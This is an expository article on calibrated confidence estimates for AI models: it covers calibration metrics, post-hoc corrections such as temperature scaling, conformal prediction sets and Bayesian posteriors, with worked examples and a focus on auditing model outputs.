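# Calibrated Uncertainty Estimates for AI Models and Their Use in Auditing

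## What calibrated uncertainty is and how it is measured

A calibrated uncertainty estimate is a probability that matches how often predictions come true. If a weather service gives a 60% chance of rain on a hundred days and it rains on about sixty of them, its forecasts are calibrated at that level. Many AI models can also estimate the probability that each of their answers is correct, which researchers call the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other confidence level.

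The tools for judging such numbers come from forecasting. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) places their development in the 1970s, when meteorologists, economists and psychologists needed a principled way to grade probability forecasts. Machine learning also uses them, because users who cannot check every answer want to know which ones to trust, and the reasons behind a neural network's answers are seldom readable. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe a model that reads eye scans. A doctor would treat a patient with a 0.1% chance of retinal disease differently from one with a 30% chance, but a classifier that gives only a label would call both healthy.

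Auditing here means any check on a model's outputs, error rate or confidence that the model does not perform itself. An auditor with time for only a hundred checks would also like to use the model's confidence estimates to choose which outputs to check. Whether the estimates are good enough for this depends on several of their properties, including calibration.

### Calibration and the reliability diagram

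The formal definition conditions on the stated number. Write $\hat p$ for the confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated if

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \hat p = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that no real model meets this standard and that no finite test could confirm that one did. Confidence varies continuously, so a test set rarely holds two answers with exactly the same confidence. In practice, evaluators group answers of similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

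Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 80 of them are right; it gives the other 100 a confidence of 0.6, and 65 are right. The model is overconfident in the first group and slightly underconfident in the second.

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the point for the first group (0.9 across, 0.8 up) is below the line and the point for the second (0.6 across, 0.65 up) is above it. Guo and colleagues used such diagrams to compare a small image classifier of an older design with a 110-layer one. The large network was more accurate but much too confident, while the small network's confidence was close to its accuracy. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents, so a large gap may involve only a handful of cases.

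The expected calibration error, or ECE, puts the diagram into one number. Divide the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weight each gap by the bin's share of the $n$ answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

For the 200 answers, this gives ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.05 = 0.075. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap, here 0.10, and suits settings where poor calibration in one confidence range would do real harm.

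*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two guarantees for anyone who acts on calibrated probabilities: their actual losses will match the losses they expect, and no other rule based on the same probabilities would do better. Neither holds for the example model. Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and a human check a loss of 0.15, so that accepting an answer is better whenever its chance of error is below 0.15. A user who trusts the model's 0.9 accepts all hundred answers in that group and expects a loss of 10, but the actual loss is 20. Sending all of them to a human would have reduced the loss to 15, and the user would have done so if the model had given 0.8.

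### Ranking is a separate ability

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Of the 200 answers, 145 are correct, an accuracy of 0.725. A forecaster who assigns 0.725 to every answer has an ECE of zero but cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), a survey of the theory, makes the general point that a forecaster who always predicts the average is perfectly calibrated, just like one who knows the true probability of every case.

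The missing property is ranking ability, the tendency of right answers to carry higher confidence than wrong ones. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The constant forecaster scores 0.5, the same as guessing. The example model scores 0.59, which is poor but better than guessing.

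AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Relabeling the model's 0.9 as 0.8 and its 0.6 as 0.65 would make it perfectly calibrated on these answers but leave its AUROC at 0.59. A model can also rank answers perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. If it gives 0.6 to every right answer and 0.4 to every wrong one, its AUROC is 1 and its ECE is 0.4.

*CALIBER* (2026), a study of language models that give their confidence before and after reasoning, reports AUROC beside ECE for this reason. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, go further and say that ranking-based measures have a major flaw because they ignore inflated or deflated confidence as long as the order does not change. That seems too strong as a general claim, because someone who only needs to know which answers to check first needs only the right order. The confidence values themselves must be accurate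 when someone uses them to decide whether an answer is safe enough to use without a check.

### Scoring rules that combine the two

A third family of measures grades each probability against what happened. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

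Log loss, which is also the standard training objective for classifiers, uses logarithms instead:

$$\mathrm{Log\ loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr].$$

Lower is better for both. They differ most at the extremes, where a wrong answer at confidence 1 adds at most 1 to the sum of squares but makes the log loss infinite.

Both are proper scoring rules. In the definition that Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give, a rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if nothing else does as well. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the true chance is $q$ and the forecaster reports $p$, the expected score is

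$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $p = q$. Many natural-looking scores fail the test. Under the plain absolute difference $|p - y|$, a forecaster who believes 0.8 does best by reporting 1. ECE fails it too, in a different way: the example model could cut its ECE from 0.075 to zero by throwing away what it knows and giving 0.725 everywhere. A developer whom an auditor grades on ECE alone has that option.

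| Confidence given to the 200 answers | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model as it stands (0.9 and 0.6) | 0.075 | 0.200 | 0.599 | 0.59 |
| Always 0.725 | 0 | 0.199 | 0.588 | 0.50 |
| Model recalibrated (0.8 and 0.65) | 0 | 0.194 | 0.574 | 0.59 |
| Timid forecaster (0.6 if right, 0.4 if wrong) | 0.400 | 0.160 | 0.511 | 1.00 |

Splitting up the Brier score explains why the model and the constant forecaster come out almost level. Any proper score is the sum of a calibration error and a remainder that depends on how well the forecasts sort the cases. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) credit this result to earlier work by Bröcker. The model's score of 0.200 is the sum of a squared calibration error of 0.006 and a remainder of 0.194. The constant forecaster has no calibration error and a remainder of 0.199. So the model gains about as much from sorting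 as it loses from miscalibration, and recalibration removes the loss while keeping the gain. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) groups the Brier score with ECE, as a test of whether confidence agrees with correctness, and sets AUROC apart, but the decomposition shows that the Brier score also depends on how well the forecasts sort the cases, as AUROC does.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 language models 200 private multiple-choice questions and had each model give a probability with its answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, with 82.7% correct, and the paper names Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated. However, both models have a Brier score of 0.103 to three decimals, and Brier scores don't measure calibration alone.

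The benchmark's baseline is a guesser who picks one of four options at random and gives 25% confidence, which scores 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. That alone does not prove they are miscalibrated, because a perfectly calibrated model that is right half the time and always gives 50% scores 0.25. But no perfectly calibrated model can score above 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, must be badly miscalibrated whatever its accuracy.

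The human result may be the most informative. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got only 70.5% right but still achieved a Brier score of 0.105. Assigning a confidence of 0.705 to every answer would have given a worse score of 0.208, so the volunteer had a good sense of which answers were right. However, ffrench-Constant and colleagues report results for only one person.

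### How ECE can mislead

ECE remains the most common measure in the literature, but it has faults besides not measuring ranking. One is that its value depends on the bins. With ten bins of equal width, the example model's two groups fall into separate bins and the ECE is 0.075. With two bins split at 0.5, both groups fall into the upper bin, where average confidence is 0.75 and accuracy is 0.725. The same model's ECE drops to 0.025 because one group's overconfidence partly cancels the other's underconfidence.

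Gopalan and Hu give a more extreme example with two questions, one whose answer is always "no" and one whose answer is always "yes". A predictor that gives both a probability of ½ for "yes" is perfectly calibrated. If the first forecast falls by a tiny amount ε and the second rises by ε, the exact ECE jumps from 0 to ½ − ε, because the two forecasts now have different values and the outcome at each value is certain. Binning does not solve this problem. With an odd number of bins, ½ is in the middle of a bin, so both forecasts fall in that bin and the binned ECE is 0. With an even number, a bin boundary separates the forecasts and the binned ECE is close to ½.

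Small samples tend to inflate ECE. If a model is perfectly calibrated at 0.8, the fraction correct in a sample of ten answers at that confidence will differ from 0.8 by about 0.10 on average. With a hundred answers, the average gap is still about 0.03. ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel, and it counts this noise as miscalibration. Berta and colleagues describe the binned estimate as biased, with a tendency to overestimate, and prove that no unbiased estimator exists even in the simplest setting.

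The bias can also run the other way. With unlimited data, the only bias left comes from errors cancelling inside bins, which makes the estimate too low. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found errors in both directions at realistic sample sizes, and found that more bins do not always help. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives that the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of test cases. The error in the estimate then shrinks so slowly that halving it takes about eight times as many labelled answers. This result assumes that accuracy varies smoothly with confidence. Gopalan and colleagues note that without such an assumption, no finite number of samples is enough to audit ECE.

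Finally, ECE averages over all answers, so it cannot show whether a model is calibrated within subgroups, which is a stricter requirement. The hundred answers at 0.9 might cover fifty easy questions that the model always gets right and fifty harder ones that it gets right 60% of the time.

### Smooth calibration and distance to calibration

The jump in the two-question example points to a repair. ECE has a second, equivalent definition. Give each confidence level $p$ a weight $w(p)$ between −1 and 1, average the weight times the difference between outcome and confidence, and choose the weights that make the result largest:

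$$\max_{w}\ \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,w(p)\,(y - p)\,]\,\bigr|.$$

If any weights are allowed, the maximum is the ECE. Smooth calibration error allows only weights that change no faster than the confidence, so two nearly equal forecasts must have nearly equal weights. In the two-question example, the smooth error is therefore on the order of ε, as one would expect. For the model with 200 answers, ECE uses weights of −1 at 0.9 and +1 at 0.6, which gives 0.075. Smooth calibration lets the two weights differ by at most 0.3, so the error is largest with weights of −1 at 0.9 and −0.7 at 0.6, which give 0.0325. The smaller figure doesn't mean the model is better calibrated, because the two measures use different scales.

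Distance to calibration is how far, on average, a model's probabilities would have to move to become perfectly calibrated. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proposed it as the ground truth for judging other measures. ECE and its usual binned versions failed the paper's test, while smooth calibration, a kernel-based measure and a modified form of binning passed.

The distance depends on the model's inputs, but an auditor often has only pairs of confidence and outcome. Gopalan and Hu show that such pairs are not enough, in general, to distinguish a model at a distance of 0.1 from one at 0.02. According to *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026), smooth calibration error is essentially the best approximation to the distance that such pairs allow, and it can be estimated efficiently from samples. However, a small smooth calibration error protects decision makers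 only if they respond gradually to the probabilities or add some randomness, and even then their possible loss shrinks more slowly than the error.

Berta and colleagues keep the usual definition of calibration error but improve the estimate. They fit a correction to the model's confidence on part of the labelled data, apply it to the rest, and measure how much a suitably chosen proper score improves. With the Brier score, the improvement in the running example is the 0.006 found above; other scores give the ordinary ECE. An imperfect correction removes only part of the error, so the estimate is too low on average. For an auditor who wants to show that a model is miscalibrated, an underestimate is safer than an overestimate.

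### Two kinds of uncertainty

A probability of 0.5 can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. If a coin is known to be fair, the right probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5, and seeing more tosses won't improve that prediction. If the coin's bias is unknown, and every bias from always tails to always heads is equally plausible, the right probability for the first toss is also 0.5, but after a hundred tosses with eighty heads it will be close to 0.8. Uncertainty that comes from randomness in the outcome is called aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, which one could in principle remedy, is called epistemic. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the field's standard introduction to the distinction.

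The most widely used formula measures both in terms of entropy, a measure of unpredictability that equals one bit for a 50:50 event. With $\theta$ for the unknown bias and $y$ for the next toss,

$$\underbrace{H[y]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[H[y \mid \theta]\bigr]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The last term is the mutual information between a toss and the coin's bias. For the fair coin, the whole bit is aleatoric. For the coin of unknown bias, about 0.72 bits are aleatoric and 0.28 epistemic. A third coin has either two heads or two tails. Its tosses aren't random once we know which, so the whole bit is epistemic. A forecaster who gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss of many coins of each type is calibrated in all three cases. Because calibration doesn't distinguish these cases, some methods also predict how far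 the true probability may be from the stated one.

The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty has drawn heavy criticism. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone with full knowledge of a fair coin's physical state could predict the toss better than chance, and the aleatoric uncertainty would become epistemic. The labels therefore make sense only relative to a model of the situation.

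Two papers at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning extended this argument. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that the aleatoric-epistemic view is too simple because researchers use the two words for many distinct quantities, including the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data, and the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data. The entropy formula only estimates that last quantity, sometimes very poorly. The paper proposes starting from the decision at hand and its losses. Uncertainty is then the expected loss after choosing the best action, which equals variance under squared loss and entropy under log loss.

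Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, list seven schools of thought and show that they contradict each other on the coin with two heads or two tails. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, it is at its maximum. If it means the number of remaining hypotheses, it is close to zero, since there are only two. They also report experiments in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods, so the two estimates measured nearly the same thing despite their different definitions.

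A later paper, *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026), disputes the link between "epistemic" and "reducible". It constructs a case with no randomness in which no amount of ordinary data helps, but a single observation of a different kind removes all doubt. Whether uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on what one can observe. If the two-headed or two-tailed coin were in a locked drawer, for example, watching other coins would teach nothing about it, but one look inside the drawer would show which kind it was.

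The distinction still helps in deciding what to do. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an ambiguous request calls for the agent to ask a clarifying question, while a missing fact calls for it to search or hand the case to someone else. It also lists sources of uncertainty that fit neither kind neatly, such as uncertainty that one agent passes to another. It is useful for an auditor to ask what would reduce the uncertainty, and the answer is much stronger evidence than a pair of scores labelled aleatoric and epistemic.

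### What an audit may examine

An audit can assess a single output, the model's overall error rate, or the confidence the model reports. Current practice tends to blur these. Evaluators grade answers by error rate and confidence by AUROC, ECE or Brier score, as Estienne and colleagues describe, while the user has to accept or reject one answer at a time. In *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, Trivedi and Nord (2025) use the term "construct drift" for the general mistake of computing uncertainty for one object and using it to support a claim about another.

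For single outputs, confidence mainly helps auditors decide which ones to check first, so the ranking of the scores matters most. An auditor who checks the hundred answers at 0.6 finds 35 of the example model's 55 errors, while checking a random hundred would find 27 or 28 on average. Recalibration would not change that result. A single wrong answer at 0.9 does not show that the model is miscalibrated, since one in ten such answers should be wrong.

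Estimating the overall error rate, by contrast, requires only that the average confidence be correct. The model's average confidence of 0.75 implies an error rate of 25%, which is close to the true 27.5% only because two mistakes offset each other. The constant forecaster gets the rate exactly right, even though it is useless for choosing what to check.

To audit a model's reported confidence, the auditor checks whether answers given with 0.9 confidence are right about 90% of the time. This requires answers whose correctness someone has established independently, and the smaller the gap between confidence and accuracy, the more answers are needed to detect it. If the model were calibrated at 0.9, the number right out of 100 would typically differ from 90 by about three, so 80 right is strong evidence of overconfidence. At 0.6, the number would typically differ from 60 by about five, so 65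 right could easily be due to chance.

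## Correcting a network's confidence after training

Post-hoc calibration corrects a trained model's confidence without changing the network. For example, a model may be right on only 80% of the answers it gives with 0.9 confidence. The developer, or anyone else who can see the outputs, can collect labelled cases not used in training, called the calibration set, and use them to learn how confidence relates to accuracy. They can then correct the confidence of later outputs to match.

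### Softmax outputs and overconfidence

A network that sorts inputs into $K$ classes computes a score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the network picks the first class with a confidence of about 0.94. The formula turns any logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, but it doesn't ensure that those numbers match how often the network is right.

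Classifiers usually train on log loss, a proper scoring rule, but training can still fail to produce that agreement because large networks can fit their training cases almost perfectly. Suppose a network already classifies every training case correctly, each with the logits above. Its log loss is 0.066 per case. Doubling the logits raises the confidence to 0.997 and cuts the loss to 0.003 without changing any answers, so training keeps pushing the logits up. But if the network is right on 90% of new cases, and the second class is correct in the rest, the same doubling raises the average loss on those cases from 0.37 to 0.60.

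Guo and colleagues saw this happen in a 110-layer image classifier. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test log loss got worse. Most of the networks they tested had an ECE between 4% and 10%, and one 110-layer network reached 16.5% on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. These results surprised them because a 2005 comparison had found neural networks well calibrated on two-class tasks. ECE rose with depth and width, and fell with more weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They did not claim these factors caused the miscalibration.

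This work's evidence that modern networks are overconfident comes from the networks of 2017, though many papers still cite it for that claim. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image classifiers in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Some of the most accurate were also among the best calibrated, notably Vision Transformers, which don't use the sliding filters (convolutions) of older image networks. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones of the same family, but family mattered more than size. The amount of pretraining data had no consistent effect on calibration.

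More recent models can be underconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, classified 86.2% of test images from the ImageNet benchmark correctly but had an ECE of 9.4%, because its confidence was too low. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 3.8%. These findings contradict the 2017 results, in which networks were overconfident, and the 2021 results, in which accuracy and calibration improved together. On four sets of medical images, however, convolutional networks of both generations were the best calibrated.

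Overconfidence has not disappeared either. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images and found them overconfident at every size. Moving to a larger model in the same family improved calibration in 8 of 15 comparisons and worsened it in 7. A network's age and size are poor guides to its calibration, so someone has to measure it on the task at hand.

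### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

John Platt published the oldest of the standard corrections in 1999, for classifiers that output a score instead of a probability. For a two-class model with score $z$, Platt scaling computes

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az+b)}}$$

and chooses the numbers $a$ and $b$ that minimize log loss on the calibration set. As long as $a$ is positive, cases keep their order, so the correction cannot make the model better or worse at ranking them. It can change the predicted class, though. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = -0.5$, a score of 0.6 goes from a probability of 0.65 to one of 0.45.

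Temperature scaling drops $b$ and works for any number of classes. It divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax. At $T = 2$, the logits 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. The top probability falls from 0.94 to 0.74, but the classes stay in the same order, so the network's accuracy cannot change. Temperatures below 1 raise confidence, which suits underconfident models. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4% to 1.6% in the tests by Hekler and colleagues.

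The temperature, too, comes from minimizing log loss on the calibration set. If a hundred calibration cases all had the logits 4, 1 and 0, and the first class were correct in 74 of them, the second in 16 and the third in 10, the best temperature would be almost exactly 2. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that a single best value exists whenever the calibration set contains at least one wrong answer. If it contains none, the fit pushes the temperature towards zero and the confidence towards 1. This can easily happen with a small set. A model that is 99% accurate, for example, has a 60% chance of getting all of fifty cases right. One safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1.

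Mattei and Loureiro also show that among corrections that apply a linear formula to the logits, only temperature scaling never changes a prediction. An outside auditor who sees only probabilities can still apply it, since raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the same result as working from the logits. A 2017 paper made the method popular, but the statistician David Cox used the two-class version in 1958 to test whether a forecaster's probabilities varied too much or too little.

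Temperature scaling preserves the order of the classes for each input, but with more than two classes it can change the order of the inputs by confidence. A second input with logits 4, 1.4 and −9 has a confidence of 0.931 at temperature 1, just below the first input's 0.936. At temperature 2 its confidence is 0.78, above the first input's 0.74, because the first input has two other classes with logits fairly close to the top one and the second input has only one. So an auditor who checks the least confident answers first may check them in a different order after the correction.

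### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Histogram binning sorts the calibration cases into bins by confidence and replaces every confidence in a bin with the fraction of that bin's cases that were right. For the model with 200 answers described earlier, it would replace 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.6 with 0.65. Because the method assumes no formula, it can follow a calibration curve of any shape, but it gives all cases in a bin the same confidence and so erases any ranking among them. The new confidence is also unreliable when a bin has few cases.

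Isotonic regression also chooses the bins from the data. It fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error against the outcomes. Suppose three groups of equal size have confidences of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and accuracies of 40%, 70% and 60%. Accuracy falls from the second group to the third, so the method merges those two, and the corrected values are 0.40, 0.65 and 0.65. The method can give two cases the same corrected confidence, but it never reverses their order.

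With many classes, the usual approach is to correct each class's probability separately and then rescale them to add up to 1, which can change the predicted class. In *Order-Preserving Calibration with Input-Dependent Monotone Logit Maps*, Zhan and Shen (2026) found that histogram binning raised an ImageNet classifier's error from 17.7% to 19.9%. Correcting only the confidence in the chosen class leaves the prediction unchanged.

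### Which corrections work best

Guo and colleagues' results made temperature scaling the default. The table gives the ECE of four of their networks, in percent. The last column shows matrix scaling, which extends Platt scaling to many classes by letting each corrected logit depend on all the original logits.

| Network and data | Uncorrected | Temperature | Histogram binning | Isotonic | Matrix scaling |
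|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 layers, CIFAR-100 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 2.66 | 4.99 | 25.49 |
| 5 layers, CIFAR-100 | 4.85 | 2.02 | 6.48 | 2.35 | 13.24 |
| 152 layers, ImageNet | 5.48 | 1.86 | 4.36 | 4.77 | did not converge |
| Small text classifier, Reuters news | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.75 | 1.15 | 1.58 |

With 100 classes, matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters to fit, and the calibration set held only 5,000 images. Matrix scaling fitted the noise in those images and made calibration worse. On the Reuters data, the network was already well calibrated, and all the corrections in the table made its calibration slightly worse.

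*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of corrections on nearly 2,000 combinations of dataset and model. It ranked them by how much they improved the Brier score, because ECE can improve even when a correction makes the probabilities less informative. A correction uses only the network's outputs, so it can reduce the part of a proper score that comes from miscalibration, but not the part that reflects how well those outputs distinguish the cases. Binning methods did well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse. Smooth corrections did better, and the best one for problems with many classes had as many parameters as matrix scaling, with penalties to keep it from fitting noise.

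The gain from correction depended on the data. The uncorrected model beat fewer than 20% of the corrections on image tasks with many classes, but about half of them on two-class tasks with older models for tabular data. Berta and colleagues did not test language models.

### Corrections that adapt to the input

A single temperature rescales every input's logits by the same factor, although miscalibration can vary a great deal between inputs. Zhan and Shen looked at CIFAR-100 images whose top logit was between 10 and 11. The network was overconfident by 18 percentage points when the second-highest logit was close to the top one, but by only 4 points when the gap was larger.

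Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, set a temperature for each input $x$ with a simple formula:

$$T(x) = a\,(1 - q(x)) + b.$$

Here $q(x)$ is the share of calibration cases whose confidence is no higher than that of $x$, and the calibration set determines $a$ and $b$. If $a$ and $b$ both equal 1, the most confident inputs get a temperature of 1 and the least confident get a temperature close to 2. For a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100, the method reduced ECE from 8.6% to 2.6%, while ordinary temperature scaling reduced it to 5.3% and isotonic regression to 3.1%.

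When some classes had far fewer training images than others, the method's reported ECE was 5.1%, compared with 44.3% for ordinary temperature scaling. This is a surprisingly large gain from one extra parameter and needs replication. In Zhan and Shen's experiments, an earlier method with a separate temperature for each input barely improved on a single temperature (4.3% against 4.4%).

Their own method gives each input a function that it applies to all of that input's logits. The function turns a logit $u$ into

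$$\alpha\,\bigl(u + h(u; v)\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant, $v$ contains the input's two largest probabilities, and $h$ is a small network whose output always changes more slowly than $u$. Because of that limit on $h$, a larger logit always stays larger, and the order of the classes cannot change. On CIFAR-100 the method reached an ECE of 1.9%, against 3.4% for the best rival. Without the dependence on the input it still reached 2.5%, so more of the improvement came from the form of the function than from adapting it to each input. On ImageNet it only matched the best rival.

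The competing method uses a training penalty to encourage an order-preserving function, but does not guarantee one. In four of ten ImageNet runs, it reversed the order of many low-ranked classes, which did not show up in accuracy or ECE. Anyone who relies on the order of those classes would have to check it directly.

Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*, adapt the correction to draw reviewers' attention to probable errors. They divide cases into probably right and probably wrong, apply isotonic regression to the first group, and lower the confidence in the second. They report fewer confident errors. But some answers in the second group are right, and their lowered confidence is misleading as a probability, even if it is useful as a flag.

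### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a corrected probability, and guarantees how often such sets will contain the correct label. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common version, split conformal prediction. If a user has 99 calibration cases and accepts an error rate $\alpha$ of 10%, the sets should contain the correct label at least 90% of the time.

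1. For each calibration case, compute a score that is high when the network did badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct label.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general, with $n$ calibration cases, the threshold is the score in position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up; here that is 0.9 × 100 = 90.
3. For a new case, compute the same score for every possible label, and put each label whose score is at or below the threshold into the prediction set.

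If the threshold is 0.85, a new case with probabilities of 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10 has scores of 0.26, 0.84 and 0.90, and its set contains the first two labels. Writing $C(X)$ for the set and $Y$ for the correct label, the guarantee is

$$\Pr\bigl(Y_{\text{new}} \in C(X_{\text{new}})\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. The 100 scores are then exchangeable too, so the new case's score for its correct label is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. That score is among the 90 smallest with a probability of at least 90%. When it is, at most 89 calibration scores are smaller, so it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score, and the correct label is in the set.

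This argument holds even if the network is inaccurate or poorly calibrated. A poor network produces a high threshold and large sets. Coverage alone is therefore as easy to achieve as calibration alone. A procedure that ignores the input, returning every label 90% of the time and no label the other 10%, also has 90% coverage. The size of the calibration set limits how strict the target can be. A target error rate of 1% needs at least 99 calibration cases, because with fewer the method has to include every label.

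### What average coverage leaves open

The guaranteed 90% is an average over new cases and over the calibration sets the user might have drawn. With any one calibration set of 99 cases, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points, and by less with larger sets. *MUSE* (2026), which describes a network for radio sensing, reports 89% coverage for prediction sets aimed at 90%, with an average of 1.24 labels per set.

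Average coverage can also be high while coverage for one group is low. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients are adults and 100 are children. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 855 adults and 45 children, they cover 90% of patients but only 45% of the children. Hullman and colleagues note that coverage cannot be guaranteed for each individual input without further assumptions about the data, and that some applied papers still present conformal sets as personalized measures of uncertainty. Some variants guarantee coverage within groups chosen in advance, much as some corrections calibrate probabilities group by group, but these variants need more data.

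Exchangeability fails when the new cases come from a different population than the calibration set, so the guarantee no longer holds. Temperature scaling and the other corrections have no protection against such a shift either. Hekler and colleagues found that a severe shift can leave a corrected network worse calibrated than an uncorrected one.

### Whether prediction sets help people decide

Supporters of conformal prediction argue that a short list directs an expert's attention to the plausible answers. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor who assesses photographs of skin conditions online, with little time for each patient. Without a list, the diagnoses that come to mind may depend on which patients the doctor saw recently. Doctors also know 95% confidence intervals, so 90% coverage may feel familiar, although even researchers often misread such intervals.

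Hullman and colleagues think it is still unclear how useful the sets are for human decisions, partly because a set does not show how probable each of its members is. Suppose the threshold is again 0.85. A patient with a probability of 0.80 for psoriasis and 0.16 for melanoma gets the same set as a patient with 0.45 for psoriasis and 0.50 for melanoma, though the second case is far more urgent. A third patient, with 0.84 for psoriasis and 0.14 for melanoma, gets a set that contains only psoriasis, even though a 14% chance of a deadly cancer justifies a referral. The method treats all missed labels as equally bad. A calibrated probability lets the doctor weigh the harm of missing a melanoma against that of an unnecessary appointment.

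Hullman and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that prediction sets are optimal for someone who wants to make the worst possible outcome as good as it can be. Other users have no agreed way to choose among the labels in a set, and the expert may know things about the patient that the model does not.

Counting correct final decisions is not enough to settle the question. A doctor who follows up a probable melanoma has decided well even if it turns out to be psoriasis, but a count of correct diagnoses would record an error. Showing the probabilities beside the set would give the doctor most of the information that the set leaves out, if the probabilities are calibrated. The coverage guarantee does not require them to be calibrated.

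## Bayesian posteriors and ensembles

Temperature scaling and conformal prediction start from one trained network. But many other settings of its weights would have fitted the training data about as well, and some of them give different answers on new inputs. A Bayesian method averages the predictions of these alternatives, giving more influence to those that the data better support. If they disagree about an input, the training data do not determine the answer.

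### Bayes' rule for network weights

Write $w$ for all of a network's weights and $D$ for the training data. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}.$$

The prior $p(w)$ is the plausibility of each setting of the weights before training. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with those weights gives to the training labels. For a new input $x$, the prediction is an average over the posterior, called the posterior predictive distribution:

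$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw.$$

Suppose only three settings are possible, with posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The settings give a patient a 90%, 60% and 20% chance of disease, respectively. The posterior predictive probability is then 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.67.

Real networks have millions or billions of weights, and $p(D)$ is a sum over every possible setting of them. Trying every combination of ten values for each of only 100 weights would take $10^{100}$ evaluations. The posterior also has many separate peaks, so exploring only the settings near one good network would miss the other peaks.

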